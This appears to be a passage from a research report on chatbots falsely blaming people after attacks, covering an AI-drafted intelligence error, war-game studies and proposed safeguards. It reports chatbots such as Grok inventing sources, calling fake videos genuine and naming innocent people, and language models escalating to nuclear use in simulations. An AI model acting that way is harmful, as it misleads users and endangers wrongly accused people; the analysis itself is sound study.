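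Hanyok also found that the NSA gave the administration only the intercepts that supported the claim of an attack, although most of the relevant ones contradicted it. He believed that people within the agency had made an honest mistake and then covered it up without orders from politicians. Historians now widely accept that there was no second attack, though it is harder to establish how deliberate the cover-up was.

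Much of what went wrong with the report on the Chinese ship had also gone wrong in 1964. In both cases, someone combined pieces of intelligence that did not belong together, and the officials who had to decide saw a finished conclusion without the evidence against it. In 1964 they even had a warning from the commander on the spot. But they asked whether the attack could be confirmed, which invited people to look for supporting evidence, and they treated the intercepts as independent proof without checking which day the messages described. Johnson was also in the middle of an election campaign and under pressure to look firm, which better paperwork would not have changed.

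#### The school in Minab

The other failure the three senators cited shows that people can miss a correct warning. In late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The senators pointed to reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures: people had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and the military's computer systems did not share information with each other. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes the same view to people familiar with the bombing campaign. Those people may have had reasons to defend the technology, but a missed note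 is a plausible cause whether or not AI was involved.

### What simulated crises can tell us

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models make the decisions for simulated countries, eight at a time, over 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions they used nuclear weapons.

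Newer models have not behaved more peacefully. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered.

These results are alarming, but they are weak evidence about real decisions. The models had been told to play a leader in a game where bad choices killed nobody, and much of what they have learned about nuclear crises comes from fiction, strategy texts and other war games. The designers also decided which actions were available and how the other side could respond, and small changes to these rules can matter a great deal. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.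 The models often chose as the experts did, but they differed on some important actions, and their choices shifted with their instructions.

The simulations also test a different step from the one that failed in 2026. They measure whether a model would choose to attack, usually given accurate information. In the case of the ship, people made the decision and reversed it when they learned the information was wrong. A better experiment for this problem would give human officers a false report, with and without signs that AI had written it, and measure how many asked for the evidence.

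### Checks that could have stopped the report earlier

More accurate chatbots would help, but less than one might expect, because very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. Suppose one ship in 10,000 does, and a chatbot identifies it but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. If analysts asked about all 10,000, they would get one correct alarm and about 100 false ones. The analyst may have had good reason to suspect this ship, which would make the alarm more likely to be correct. Even so, one answer from a chatbot was far too little evidence for a boarding.

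The most useful check would have been to trace each claim to its source. The sentence about nuclear components should have cited a specific line of the manifest or a specific intercept, and somebody should have read that source. US intelligence agencies have rules that require analysts to cite their sources in finished reports, but it isn't known whether those rules applied to this report or whether it followed them. A chatbot's own citations are not enough, because the linked pages often don't support its claims. In 1964, McNamara might have seen that some of the intercepts described the first battle if he had been shown the full text and date of each one.

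A second analyst could also have caught the error, but only by starting from the original intelligence. Someone who reads the finished report, or asks the same chatbot the same question, is likely to repeat the mistake. People also become less critical when they work with AI. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton, a business school, in which users relied on a chatbot's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". It would therefore be better if the second analyst did not know the chatbot's conclusion.

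This takes time, and TechSpot reports that analysts are under growing pressure to use AI to publish faster. But aircraft and boarding teams also take time to prepare, so a second analyst could work during that time, as long as nobody gives the final order before that analyst finishes.

If the report had marked its AI-written passages, commanders would have known about them from the start instead of discovering them just before the operation. But the experiments on political messages found that labels alone do little to make people more sceptical. People will also soon stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every report. The analyst in this case apparently used AI both to tidy the wording and to reach a conclusion. It would help if labels distinguished between the two, so that only conclusions would need a second analyst's review before anyone could act on them.

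The American military has no common rule of this kind. Its principles require AI systems to be traceable and reliable, but Schuler, citing CNN, reports that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, reports that the command's head, Admiral Frank Bradley, urged caution at a conference. He was talking about AI in the use of lethal force, however, whereas the trouble with the Chinese ship began with a question about a cargo list.

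If every check had failed and Americans had boarded the ship, it would have mattered how quickly Beijing learned that the boarding was a mistake and not a deliberate provocation. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes Shen Yi, a Fudan University scholar who wants the two countries to set up ways of stopping technical failures from becoming security crises. The proposal is sensible, though the newspaper has an obvious interest in publicizing American blunders. Shen points out that neither side would have to share its military models or sensitive data.

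## How rare the risk is, and what a chatbot should do about it

Nobody has documented physical violence that followed a chatbot's wrong answer about an attack, but the best-known wrong answers are little more than a year old. Companies therefore lack good evidence of how big the risk is when they decide how cautious to make their chatbots.

### How big the risk might be

A rough estimate comes from multiplying five factors. The values below are illustrative, and few of them rest on any measurement.

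| Factor | Low value | High value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year that many people ask about | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that many people see a chatbot's false attribution | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| Chance that violence follows | 0.5% | 10% | 20 |
| Share of that violence the chatbot adds | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| People seriously harmed each time | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| **People harmed per year because of the chatbot** | **0.00001** | **60** | **6,000,000** |

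The low value for attacks roughly matches the Turing Institute's count of 15 crises in 18 months, though that count includes only crises in which AI played a role. The share the chatbot adds is the hardest factor to estimate. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* quotes Stockwell's figure that only 4–5% of the disinformation in the 2024 European elections came from AI tools. That figure measures the volume of AI material, not its effect, and AI has become much more common since then.

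The last factor varies most, and its average depends on the rare worst cases. Suppose violence follows on 100 occasions. It harms one person on 90 of them, ten people on nine, and 1,000 people on one. The average is about 12 people, and the worst occasion accounts for 85% of the harm. A safeguard that prevented only the other 99 would reduce the total harm by about 15%.

If every factor is as many times above its low value as it is below its high one, the chatbot harms about one person every 40 years. But even a 1% chance that all the high values are right adds an expected 0.6 people a year, about 25 times as many. How much to worry therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks the pessimistic case is.

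No violent episode is known to have followed a chatbot's false attribution, which gives some reason to doubt the high values. They imply three such episodes a year, or about five since March 2025, when X users could first tag Grok. At that rate, the chance of having had none would be about 0.5%. Either the values are too high, or nobody traced the violence to a chatbot. If journalists would notice only one such episode in five, the chance of knowing about none rises to 35%.

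A chatbot company mainly controls the second factor. It cannot change how many attacks happen or how angry people are, but halving the second factor halves the total harm, whatever the values of the other four.

### What the absence of known cases shows

When no violence has followed past events, the standard way to estimate how high the risk could still be is to calculate a 95% upper bound. Suppose violence follows each of *n* similar events independently with probability *p*. The chance that it follows none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, because any higher value would make a record without violence less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

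| Similar events, none followed by violence | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 15 | 20% | 18% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

The hard part is deciding which events are similar. The Turing Institute's 15 crises cannot simply be used as the sample, because few of them are known to have involved a chatbot's answer, and they include Southport, where there were riots.

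A stricter list would contain only cases in which an AI system publicly linked a real, innocent person to an attack. The three well-documented cases are those of Michael Mallinson and Hunter Kozak after the Kirk shooting and Ahmed Al Ahmed after the Bondi attack. Three cases are only enough to rule out that violence follows such an accusation more than about 63% of the time, which hardly anyone believed anyway.

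Unnoticed violence weakens the bound further. If people would learn of only a fraction *d* of the violent cases, the bound rises to about 3/(*nd*). For example, if three out of four violent cases went unnoticed, sixty peaceful events would give a bound of 20% instead of 5%.

The upper bound doesn't mean that the risk is high, because three peaceful cases are also consistent with a chance of one in a million. The calculation only shows that "it has never happened" is a weak argument, and it will stay weak for a long time. At two or three publicly known accusations a year, collecting the 300 cases needed for a bound of 1% would take more than a century. Threats and harassment are more common than physical violence, so companies can get useful evidence from them much sooner.

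### When to name a culprit

A chatbot that might know who carried out an attack can give the name or hold it back. Let *B* be the benefit of giving a correct name, *H* the harm of giving a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the name is right. On average, naming someone yields *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. If holding back yields zero, naming is better only when

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

When social media posts accuse a private person two hours after a stabbing, the benefit of a chatbot naming him correctly is small, because the user could learn the name a few hours later. A wrong answer could bring an innocent man death threats. If that harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, the chatbot should name him only if it is more than 99% sure. At 95%, roughly the accuracy of the best chatbots on ordinary news questions, the average net harm of naming him is four times the benefit of a correct answer.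 Even if the harm is only 20 times the benefit, the threshold is still just over 95%. A name taken from posts on X will rarely be that reliable.

Once the police have named a suspect, naming him does more good, because it stops people from guessing at others, as it did after the attacks in Boston and Sydney. It also does less harm if the name turns out to be wrong, because the name is already everywhere. With a benefit of 5 and a harm of 10, the threshold falls to 67%, and it is nearly certain that the police named this man. The chatbot should still say that the police have charged him, not that he did it, because the first statement remains true even if a court acquits him.

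The police need to have named the suspect, though, not just announced that they have one. On the evening of Kirk's death, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, announced that a suspect was in custody. Less than two hours later, he said the person had been released. A chatbot that had matched the first announcement to a name would have accused an innocent person while relying on the FBI's director. A report by an established news organisation may not be enough either, since Seven wrongly named Benjamin Cohen.

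The formula treats each answer separately, although the danger comes largely from many people getting the same wrong name. A company that chooses one rule for millions of users should therefore count the harm from all the answers together, which raises the threshold.

It also assumes that a correct answer harms nobody, but riots in Belfast followed accurate news about the attacker. Still, a chatbot that hid a fact the police had already published would protect hardly anyone and would give people a reason to suspect a cover-up. It is better for the chatbot to state the fact and stick to what the police have said about that one man.

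#### The cost of saying nothing

Holding back can also do harm, because the person who asked may go and find a rumour instead. If that harm is *C*, naming someone is better when *p* > (*H* − *C*)/(*B* + *H*). For the private person above, a *C* of 5 lowers the threshold from 99% to 94%. *C* would have to be very large to justify repeating a name that is as likely to be wrong as right.

A chatbot can also reduce *C* by telling users what the police have said and when they will say more, which gives users less reason to look elsewhere. A bare refusal leaves users to turn to people who are willing to guess, much as the police's silence did in the first hours after the Southport stabbings.

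### Two answers to "who did it?"

Imagine a stabbing at a market in an invented town called Eastmere. Two hours later, someone asks a chatbot who did it. Here is a weak answer:

> Multiple reports confirm that the attacker is a 34-year-old asylum seeker who arrived by boat last year and was known to mental health services. According to the BBC, police are treating the attack as terrorism. Details may change as the story develops.

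The "multiple reports" could be copies of a single post. The reference to the BBC may be invented, like Grok's references to CNN. The last sentence admits that something may be wrong but not which part, so it protects nobody. Here is a better one:

> Police have not said who did it. At 15:30 they said they had arrested a man and were not looking for anyone else. As of 16:10 they had not given his name, nationality or motive. Claims about all three are circulating on social media, but I found no police statement or original news reporting that supports them. Police expect to give an update at 18:00.

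This reply is shorter than it could be, but its first sentence answers the question. It gives times, so someone who sees a screenshot the next day can tell it is out of date. It mentions rumours without repeating them, which may make a few users curious, but many people who ask will have already seen the rumours and need to know that nobody has confirmed them.

If a user asks whether a particular man carried out an attack, the chatbot should say that it has found no reliable evidence that he was involved. It should not add his age, employer or photograph, because these details make him easier to find and don't help answer the question.

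### What makes a safeguard proportionate

A safeguard is proportionate if the harm it can be expected to prevent justifies its drawbacks on ordinary days. Attacks that many people ask about are rare, so a measure that applies to every conversation must have almost no drawbacks.

Most measures against this risk look wasteful unless a company applies them narrowly. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions about the news each year, of which 100,000 ask who carried out a recent attack, and that a caveat takes two seconds to read. If the chatbot added the caveat to every answer, users would spend about 56,000 hours a year reading it. If it added the caveat only to answers about recent attacks, they would spend about 56 hours and get the same protection.

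How easily a measure can be undone also matters. A chatbot can supply a correct name after withholding it for three hours, but it cannot take back a wrong name from everyone who has read it and passed it on. This difference justifies short delays even on thin evidence, but not permanent bans on a subject, which can be hard to remove once a company has built them and users have given up asking.

### Abstention, dates and sources

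#### Abstaining on identity and motive

The narrowest useful rule is that a chatbot does not say who carried out a recent attack, or why, until the police or a court has done so. It can still say where the attack happened, which roads are closed and how to reach the emergency services. The rule has to be limited to recent attacks because a chatbot might otherwise refuse to say who carried out old ones, such as the Oklahoma City bombing.

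Models don't reliably abstain when they should, even when they have detected a problem. When Suzgun and colleagues gave models questions containing a false detail, Claude 4.5 Sonnet often flagged the problem in its reasoning but still picked a wrong answer. Grok 4 flagged fewer of the false details but got more questions right, because its search often found the true facts. Search would be of little use two hours after an attack, when there may be no true account to find. Detecting a problem and acting on it seem to be partly separate skills, so a company would need to test both.

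Companies also have commercial reasons not to build chatbots that abstain. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in March 2026 reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. A model that learns to drop pointless caveats still has to keep the few that matter, and a user who wants the attacker's name immediately may well consider "nobody knows yet" a dead end. Stockwell complains that chatbots repackage inaccurate information in an authoritative tone when they could decline to answer.

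This rule has almost no downside on ordinary days. During an attack, its main downside is that the chatbot will sometimes withhold a correct name. The rule will also miss some cases, such as when someone searches only a person's name.

#### Dating answers and separating what is confirmed

The better Eastmere answer gives the time of each fact and separates police statements from rumours. Readers appear to need this help. In a survey cited by Suzgun and colleagues, about half of Americans who get news from chatbots said they had come across information they thought was wrong, and about a third found it hard to tell what was true.

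Nobody seems to have tested whether this format reduces false blame. The format also depends on the model getting the times right. In 1.8% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues sorted, the main problem was a confused or outdated time, and they think the true share is higher because such mistakes often occur within other kinds of error. For example, models confused the date of an event with the publication date of an article about it. A wrong time under a "confirmed" heading could be worse than no time. The software could avoid some of these mistakes by copying times from police statements instead of letting the model work them out.

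The format makes answers a sentence or two longer, which is a small price during an unfolding attack and needless for most other questions.

#### Stricter rules on sources

A chatbot could also refuse to repeat an accusation unless it comes from the police, a court or at least two news organisations that have each done their own reporting. The software would have to count original sources rather than pages. The false name from Southport soon appeared on many sites, but the early versions copied one another, so the additional pages added little evidence.

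The rule fits what is known about chatbots' mistakes, since they nearly always read the right page correctly once they find it. But they may not have access to it. In the tests by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude cited it in 0.2% or fewer. The researchers suspect the gap has as much to do with law as with technology, because the BBC restricts automated access to its site and has threatened legal action against AI companies. A chatbot that obeys publishers' restrictions may therefore be unable to read some of the outlets that check accusations most carefully, while the people who run sites like the one that invented Edward Crabtree have good reason to let it in. Publishers and AI companies could agree on access to breaking news about attacks, even if their other disputes continue.

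A rule on sources also won't help if the model ignores what it finds. In 8.2% of the errors, the model replaced the evidence with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21.2%.

The people harmed most live in places where the authorities lie or are themselves accused of the attack. After the al-Ahli explosion, officials on both sides had an interest in who was blamed. A chatbot that accepted whatever an official said would have been confidently wrong, either at first or later. In such cases, a chatbot should report who is blaming whom and what independent investigators have found, without choosing a culprit itself.

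### Photographs of suspects

Even a very accurate face-matching system will wrongly match many innocent people if it searches enough photographs. Suppose it wrongly matches one face in 100,000. If it compares a blurry picture of a gunman with ten million photographs, it will return about 100 innocent people. Even if the gunman is among the matches, any one of them has only about a 1% chance of being him. Someone who sees just the top result, with a name and an employer, will probably not think about the other 100 matches.

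A chatbot should therefore not name an unknown suspect from a photograph, say whether two pictures show the same man, or "enhance" such pictures. Stockwell warns that altered faces, like those in the Kirk case, could lead police to detain someone who had no connection to the attack, and vigilantes to target them.

Some companies already have broader rules. In 2023, OpenAI trained its first image-reading model to refuse to identify people from their faces, and Anthropic's documentation says that Claude will not name people in images. Such rules also block harmless requests, such as a blind user asking who is in a family picture or a student asking which president a photo shows. A ban covering only suspects and people at the scene of a recent attack would allow most of these requests, but the model would have to work out what an image shows, and users can lie about that.

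The ban should not cover other checks on images. A chatbot can show that a video is old or from another country by finding an earlier copy. The video that spread in Torre Pacheco showed a different assault, and such a search might have revealed this without identifying anyone.

### Warnings and a crisis setting

In its report on AI and crises, the Turing Institute proposed that chatbots display a pop-up warning that users cannot rely on their results while an incident is unfolding, according to The Independent. The researchers also want chatbots to automatically flag the limits of their fact-checking. Horton notes that they also see an opportunity for chatbots to pass on accurate information from the authorities.

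The case for a warning is that accuracy on ordinary days makes people careless. Suzgun and colleagues argue that people will trust a system that fails 5% of the time in a way they would not trust one that fails 30% of the time. Someone who has had good answers for months can't tell that today's question is much harder. A warning shown only during attacks would alert them without interrupting them on other days.

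But in experiments, general warnings have done little to stop people from believing a particular falsehood. A pop-up also doesn't carry over when the person who asked copies the answer into a family group chat, and people reading Grok's public replies on X may never see it. A pop-up is worth having as an extra, but it doesn't protect an innocent man if the chatbot then names him, so the caution has to be in the answer itself.

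A company could go further by switching on a temporary crisis setting when a major attack happens. For questions about the attack, the chatbot would give no names without official confirmation and would use fewer sources. Staff would also watch for names that suddenly become common in users' questions. The setting would expire after, say, three days unless someone renewed it. Google already does something similar when it turns off its AI summaries for some searches about breaking news.

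The setting should apply to a single attack, not the whole chatbot. If there were 100 attacks a year and the setting stayed on for three days per attack, a global setting would be on for more than half the year. People would stop noticing it, and users asking about unrelated news would get worse answers. A setting tied to one attack affects only the few users who ask about it.

Somebody also has to decide when to switch it on. Staff in California will hear about a shooting in Utah within minutes, but they may not hear about a rumour in a town in Maharashtra until people are dead. A sudden rise in questions about one place or name, in any language, would be a better signal than American headlines. Governments might also try to misuse the setting by asking for it whenever the news embarrasses them. In a submission to Ofcom, the British regulator, Full Fact recommends that online services' plans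 for such incidents have different levels of severity, and that the services tell users clearly when they put a plan into effect. If companies did this and also published the reason and the end date, outsiders could see whether anyone was misusing the setting.

### Correcting earlier answers

A chatbot usually corrects a false answer only if somebody asks again, but the company often has a record of who received the answer and could send them a correction.

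Suppose a chatbot has told 3,000 people that a particular man carried out an attack in Eastmere, and the police then clear him. The company could find the conversations that contain his name and put a message at the top of each user's screen: "Yesterday this chatbot gave you the wrong name for the Eastmere attacker. The man it named had nothing to do with the attack." The message should not repeat the name, because some of the 3,000 will have forgotten it. On X, the company could delete Grok's false posts or attach corrections, instead of leaving users to press for them.

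The best evidence that corrections work is indirect. In experiments on conspiracy theories, people mostly gave up the false claims an AI had told them once it admitted the error, but the AI did so immediately rather than a day later. A correction also can't reach people who heard the name from a user. It comes too late to stop violence in the first hours, but it may still help because threats often go on for days.

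The drawbacks are modest, and the system runs only on days when there is an attack. The company has to search users' conversations, which they may dislike, though a program can look for a single name without anyone reading the rest. The company also has to admit a mistake that could bring a lawsuit, which may be the main obstacle.

Of all these measures, declining to state an attacker's identity or motive offers the best trade-off, because it removes the dangerous claim from the answer and has almost no downside when there has been no recent attack. It works properly only with a rule on sources that sets when the chatbot may start answering. Corrections are the best remedy for the mistakes that remain. The evidence for pop-up warnings is weaker, but they are cheap and easy to remove, so a company loses little by trying them.

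### What the companies' documents say

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, covers most of the principles behind these measures. In August 2026, according to the release notes, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant when someone asks why an asylum seeker committed a stabbing and nobody knows who did it. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented a version reorganised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of its actions, which here include threats against a wrongly named man.

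Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the top level of rules, which no user or developer can override, puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information than it did in the previous version. Users can override lower-level principles by asking. But a user who says "just give me your best guess" can accept only their own risk of being misinformed, not the risk of death threats to a stranger. A rule against accusing private people would therefore need to be at the top level.

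Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about hard cases. A user asking "Who did it?" two hours after an attack is a hard case, because being helpful and being careful seem to require different answers.

The Spec also sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's tests, the later GPT-5 models' overall compliance was in the mid-to-high 80% range. Those tests covered the whole Spec, so compliance on questions about attacks could be better or worse.

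Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude as emphasising character and virtue, where OpenAI emphasises rules. Under the constitution, Claude should be calibrated, meaning it should express only as much confidence as the evidence supports. A calibrated chatbot would not turn "posts on X allege" into "police confirm", but it could still repeat a name that is 60% likely to be right. To decide whether to withhold the name, it has to weigh the harm to the man, and the constitution leaves that largely to Claude's judgment.

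Google comes closest to addressing the problem directly. Its policy guidelines for the Gemini app say Gemini should avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, and one of the examples they have given is false news about ongoing violence. A false accusation during an attack fits that description well.

xAI publishes the default instructions it gives Grok. Of the five leading systems that Suzgun and colleagues compared, only Grok and Claude have published theirs in a form that outsiders can quote. A version of Grok's instructions from July 2025 told it to look for sources representing all sides when analysing current events, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. That may be reasonable advice for a political argument. After a stabbing, there are no "sides" to the question of who held the knife, and a chatbot that distrusts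 newspapers could end up giving more weight to anonymous posts. xAI changes these instructions often, so the 2025 wording may not describe how Grok works today.

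## What police, platforms and lawmakers can do

A chatbot company controls only its own product. The police decide what the public learns about a suspect, social networks control how easily a rumour spreads, and lawmakers decide what companies must do about it. Most of their measures date from before chatbots were common, and few affect what a chatbot tells someone in private.

### Releasing facts sooner

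British police say little about suspects partly because of the Contempt of Court Act 1981. Once police have made an arrest, a court can fine or jail anyone who publishes something that creates a substantial risk of seriously prejudicing the trial, even unintentionally. The law is meant to keep jurors from deciding a case on what they read beforehand. Other rules normally stop the press from naming defendants under 18. The Act and these rules both applied in the Southport case, where the suspect was 17. The Home Affairs Committee blamed them for the shortage of official information, according to The Independent's *Southport riot police were held back by ‘outdated’ social media laws* (2025).

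Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, said the authorities could and should have released more about the suspect straight away, The Guardian reports. But police caution was understandable, because misjudging the contempt of court rules could wreck a murder trial. The government has asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to review those rules.

In August 2025 the National Police Chiefs' Council and the College of Policing issued interim guidance for England and Wales. It encourages forces to consider releasing a suspect's nationality and ethnicity when they charge someone in a high-profile case, particularly if false claims are spreading or public safety is at risk. The police decide whether to release these details, and the Home Office decides whether to confirm someone's immigration status.

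The guidance applies once a suspect is charged, which would have been too late for the Southport mosque. Rioters attacked it on Tuesday evening, and prosecutors did not charge Rudakubana until the following night. The guidance also does not cover religion, the one part of the rumour that the police had not contradicted. In Liverpool, the police calmed speculation by describing the driver within about two hours, long before any charge.

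Disclosing a suspect's ethnicity on arrest has its own risk, because the person arrested may not be involved. After a mass stabbing on a train near Huntingdon in November 2025, police said they had arrested a black British man and a British man of Caribbean descent. They released the second man later that day after finding he was not involved. They had not named him, so he was spared Michael Mallinson's experience, but they had briefly and mistakenly linked another group to the attack.

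#### When the facts are inflammatory

Anti-racism campaigners object that publishing a suspect's ethnicity encourages people to treat it as an explanation for the crime. In Belfast, riots followed accurate information. Full Fact's *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons from the Southport* (2025) warns that the success in Liverpool may not be repeatable.

If the police released facts about suspects only when they would calm people, the public would soon notice. Suppose half of the suspects in notorious cases are white British, and the police reveal this detail for 90% of them but reveal the ethnicity of only 10% of the others. When the police say nothing, there is then a 90% chance that the suspect is not white British. People could therefore infer a suspect's ethnicity from the police's silence, but less reliably than if the police had disclosed it.

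A consistent rule avoids this, and some evidence suggests that it does not increase hostility. In 2016 a German newspaper, the Sächsische Zeitung, began reporting the origin of every criminal suspect, including Germans. Sekou Keita, Thomas Renault and Jérôme Valette found in *The Usual Suspects* (2024) that mentioning the origin of German offenders made readers less worried about immigration, apparently because it put crimes by foreigners in proportion. However, the study covered routine crime reporting, so it offers little evidence of how people would react on the night after children have been murdered.

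On balance, the police should release information about an attack early, follow the same rule each time, and leave out details that would identify anyone they have not charged. Early disclosure can harm fair trials and privacy, but it does not restrict free speech. Its benefit is limited because some people distrust the police and will take any statement from them as part of a cover-up.

This measure does reach private chatbot answers. A chatbot that searches the web can pass on a police statement minutes after it appears, if the police publish it as timestamped plain text on an open web page. A statement posted only as a picture on a social network is harder for both chatbots and people to find.

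### Slowing the rumour down

#### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp responded to the Indian lynchings by making messages harder to pass on. In July 2018 it stopped users in India from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once, and it extended the limit worldwide in January 2019. Since April 2020, users have been able to forward a message to only one chat at a time if it has already passed through a chain of five or more people.

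WhatsApp has said that the earlier limits reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide, and that the 2020 change reduced these highly forwarded messages by 70%. Nobody outside the company can check either figure, because WhatsApp encrypts messages. Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues used data from public groups to simulate the five-chat limit in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). In their model, the limit delayed messages considerably but did not stop the most viral ones from spreading through the network.

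Delaying a rumour still helps, because a correction can overtake it. But WhatsApp has also raised its limit on group size. In 2018 a user could forward a message to five groups of up to 256 members, reaching at most 1,280 people. A group can now have 1,024 members, so forwarding to a single group can reach almost as many.

It is unclear how many lives the limits saved. Killings over kidnapping rumours became less common in India after the summer of 2018, but police were also making arrests and warning villagers, and the rumours led to another wave of mob attacks in the country's north in 2019. Forwarding limits also wouldn't stop a lynching that starts from one message in one village group.

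WhatsApp's forwarding limit restricts speech only slightly, and it restricts everyone equally. WhatsApp does not have to read a message or judge whether it is true, so no official or employee can use the limit to suppress an opinion. The limit slows accurate warnings as much as false ones. It does not affect what a chatbot tells a user, and if the user copies that answer into a group, it counts as a new message that nobody has forwarded.

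#### Community Notes

Community Notes reduce the spread of the posts they are attached to. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 posts on X in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. Once a note appeared, a post received about 46% fewer reposts than similar posts without one, but over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%.

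Those two figures differ because the notes appear late. If a note prevents 46% of later reposts but only 12% of the total, roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when it appeared. A note that appeared after only a tenth of them would have cut the total by about 41%. In an earlier study, Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that introducing the notes had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and they also suspected that the notes came too late.

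Community notes are especially ineffective after attacks. Full Fact cites research by Demos, a British think tank, in which only 4.6% of the notes studied were publicly visible during the Southport riots. To be shown, a note needs support from people who usually disagree, and they seldom agree about an attack that has intensified an argument over immigration.

Even in Liverpool, where the police had released the facts, few notes appeared. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fuelling Hate* identified 55 false or misleading posts about the driver in the two days after the attack, and only two displayed a note. The 55 posts had 29 million views, compared with 24.7 million for the news and official posts it examined. The centre campaigns against X and chose which posts to compare, so the two totals do not fairly represent everything people saw.

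Full Fact and Demos have proposed that outside experts could help get important notes published faster in emergencies. This would probably save hours, but the notes are hard to dismiss as censorship because no chosen authority decides what they say, and the proposal would give that up. Even a wrong note does less damage to speech than a wrong removal, because the original post stays up.

Notes can appear under Grok's public replies but not under a private answer. Messaging apps offer a closer equivalent for private answers. Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board*, describes a chatbot that checks suspicious links sent by users of LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan. It compares each link with claims already checked by people and lets users pass anything new to human fact-checkers. It handled more than 230,000 submissions about health during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first hours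 after an attack, however, most rumours would be new, so users would have to wait for a fact-checker.

#### Labels on AI-made footage

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook page based in the Philippines that presented itself as a news source posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings, supposedly in the Israeli city of Haifa. Meta, which owns Facebook, left it up without a label. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, ruled in March 2026 that Meta should have given the video a "high-risk" AI label. The Board also criticised Meta for relying too much on users to declare AI material.

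Governments also share AI-made content without declaring it. Stockwell told the Board that Iran's supreme leader had posted an AI-made image of missile strikes, which received over six million views, and that Israel's foreign minister had shared an AI-made clip of a precise strike on the gates of Tehran's Evin prison. The real attack on the prison killed civilians. Other fakes involved countries that were not fighting, such as a video in which Pakistan's defence minister seemed to say that his government had warned Iran of the Israeli attack. Falsely blaming a country in this way could widen a war.

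Chatbots can undo the effect of a label. Stockwell reports that Grok described AI-made videos of missiles hitting Israeli cities as genuine when users asked about them, while civilians were trying to find out where it was safe to go.

Labelling only some fakes can also make the others more believable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this with headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). Participants who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of the false headlines. Among participants who saw warnings on some of the false headlines, the figure was 16% for those with warnings and 36% for those without. A platform that misses most fakes could therefore do harm by labelling the few it catches.

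An AI label also doesn't help when nobody is deceived. Viewers could see, for example, that the AI-made images Stockwell mentions from after the Southport murders were cartoons. The images portrayed Muslim men as a threat to British women.

Labelling pictures and videos as AI-generated restricts speech very little if the labels are accurate, but a wrong label can discredit real evidence of a war crime, which is a good reason to let people appeal. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but it exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. These labels also don't address misinformation in chatbots' written answers.

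#### Cutting off the money

In a seminar summarised by CREST (2026), a British security research centre, Stephen Campbell of the DISARM Foundation argued that much of the spread of the Southport rumours was due to websites that earn money from clicks, not foreign states. Channel3Now fits that description. If these publishers are motivated by income, cutting it off should put some of them out of business without banning any speech.

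Nobody seems to have measured how much false blame after an attack would fall if fake news sites lost the income from advertisements on their pages. The nearest evidence comes from Facebook's ban on such sites paying to promote their stories. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found in 2018 that after the ban, the sharing of false articles about vaccines fell by 75% on Facebook compared with Twitter. Losing advertising income might affect the sites less, or more slowly.

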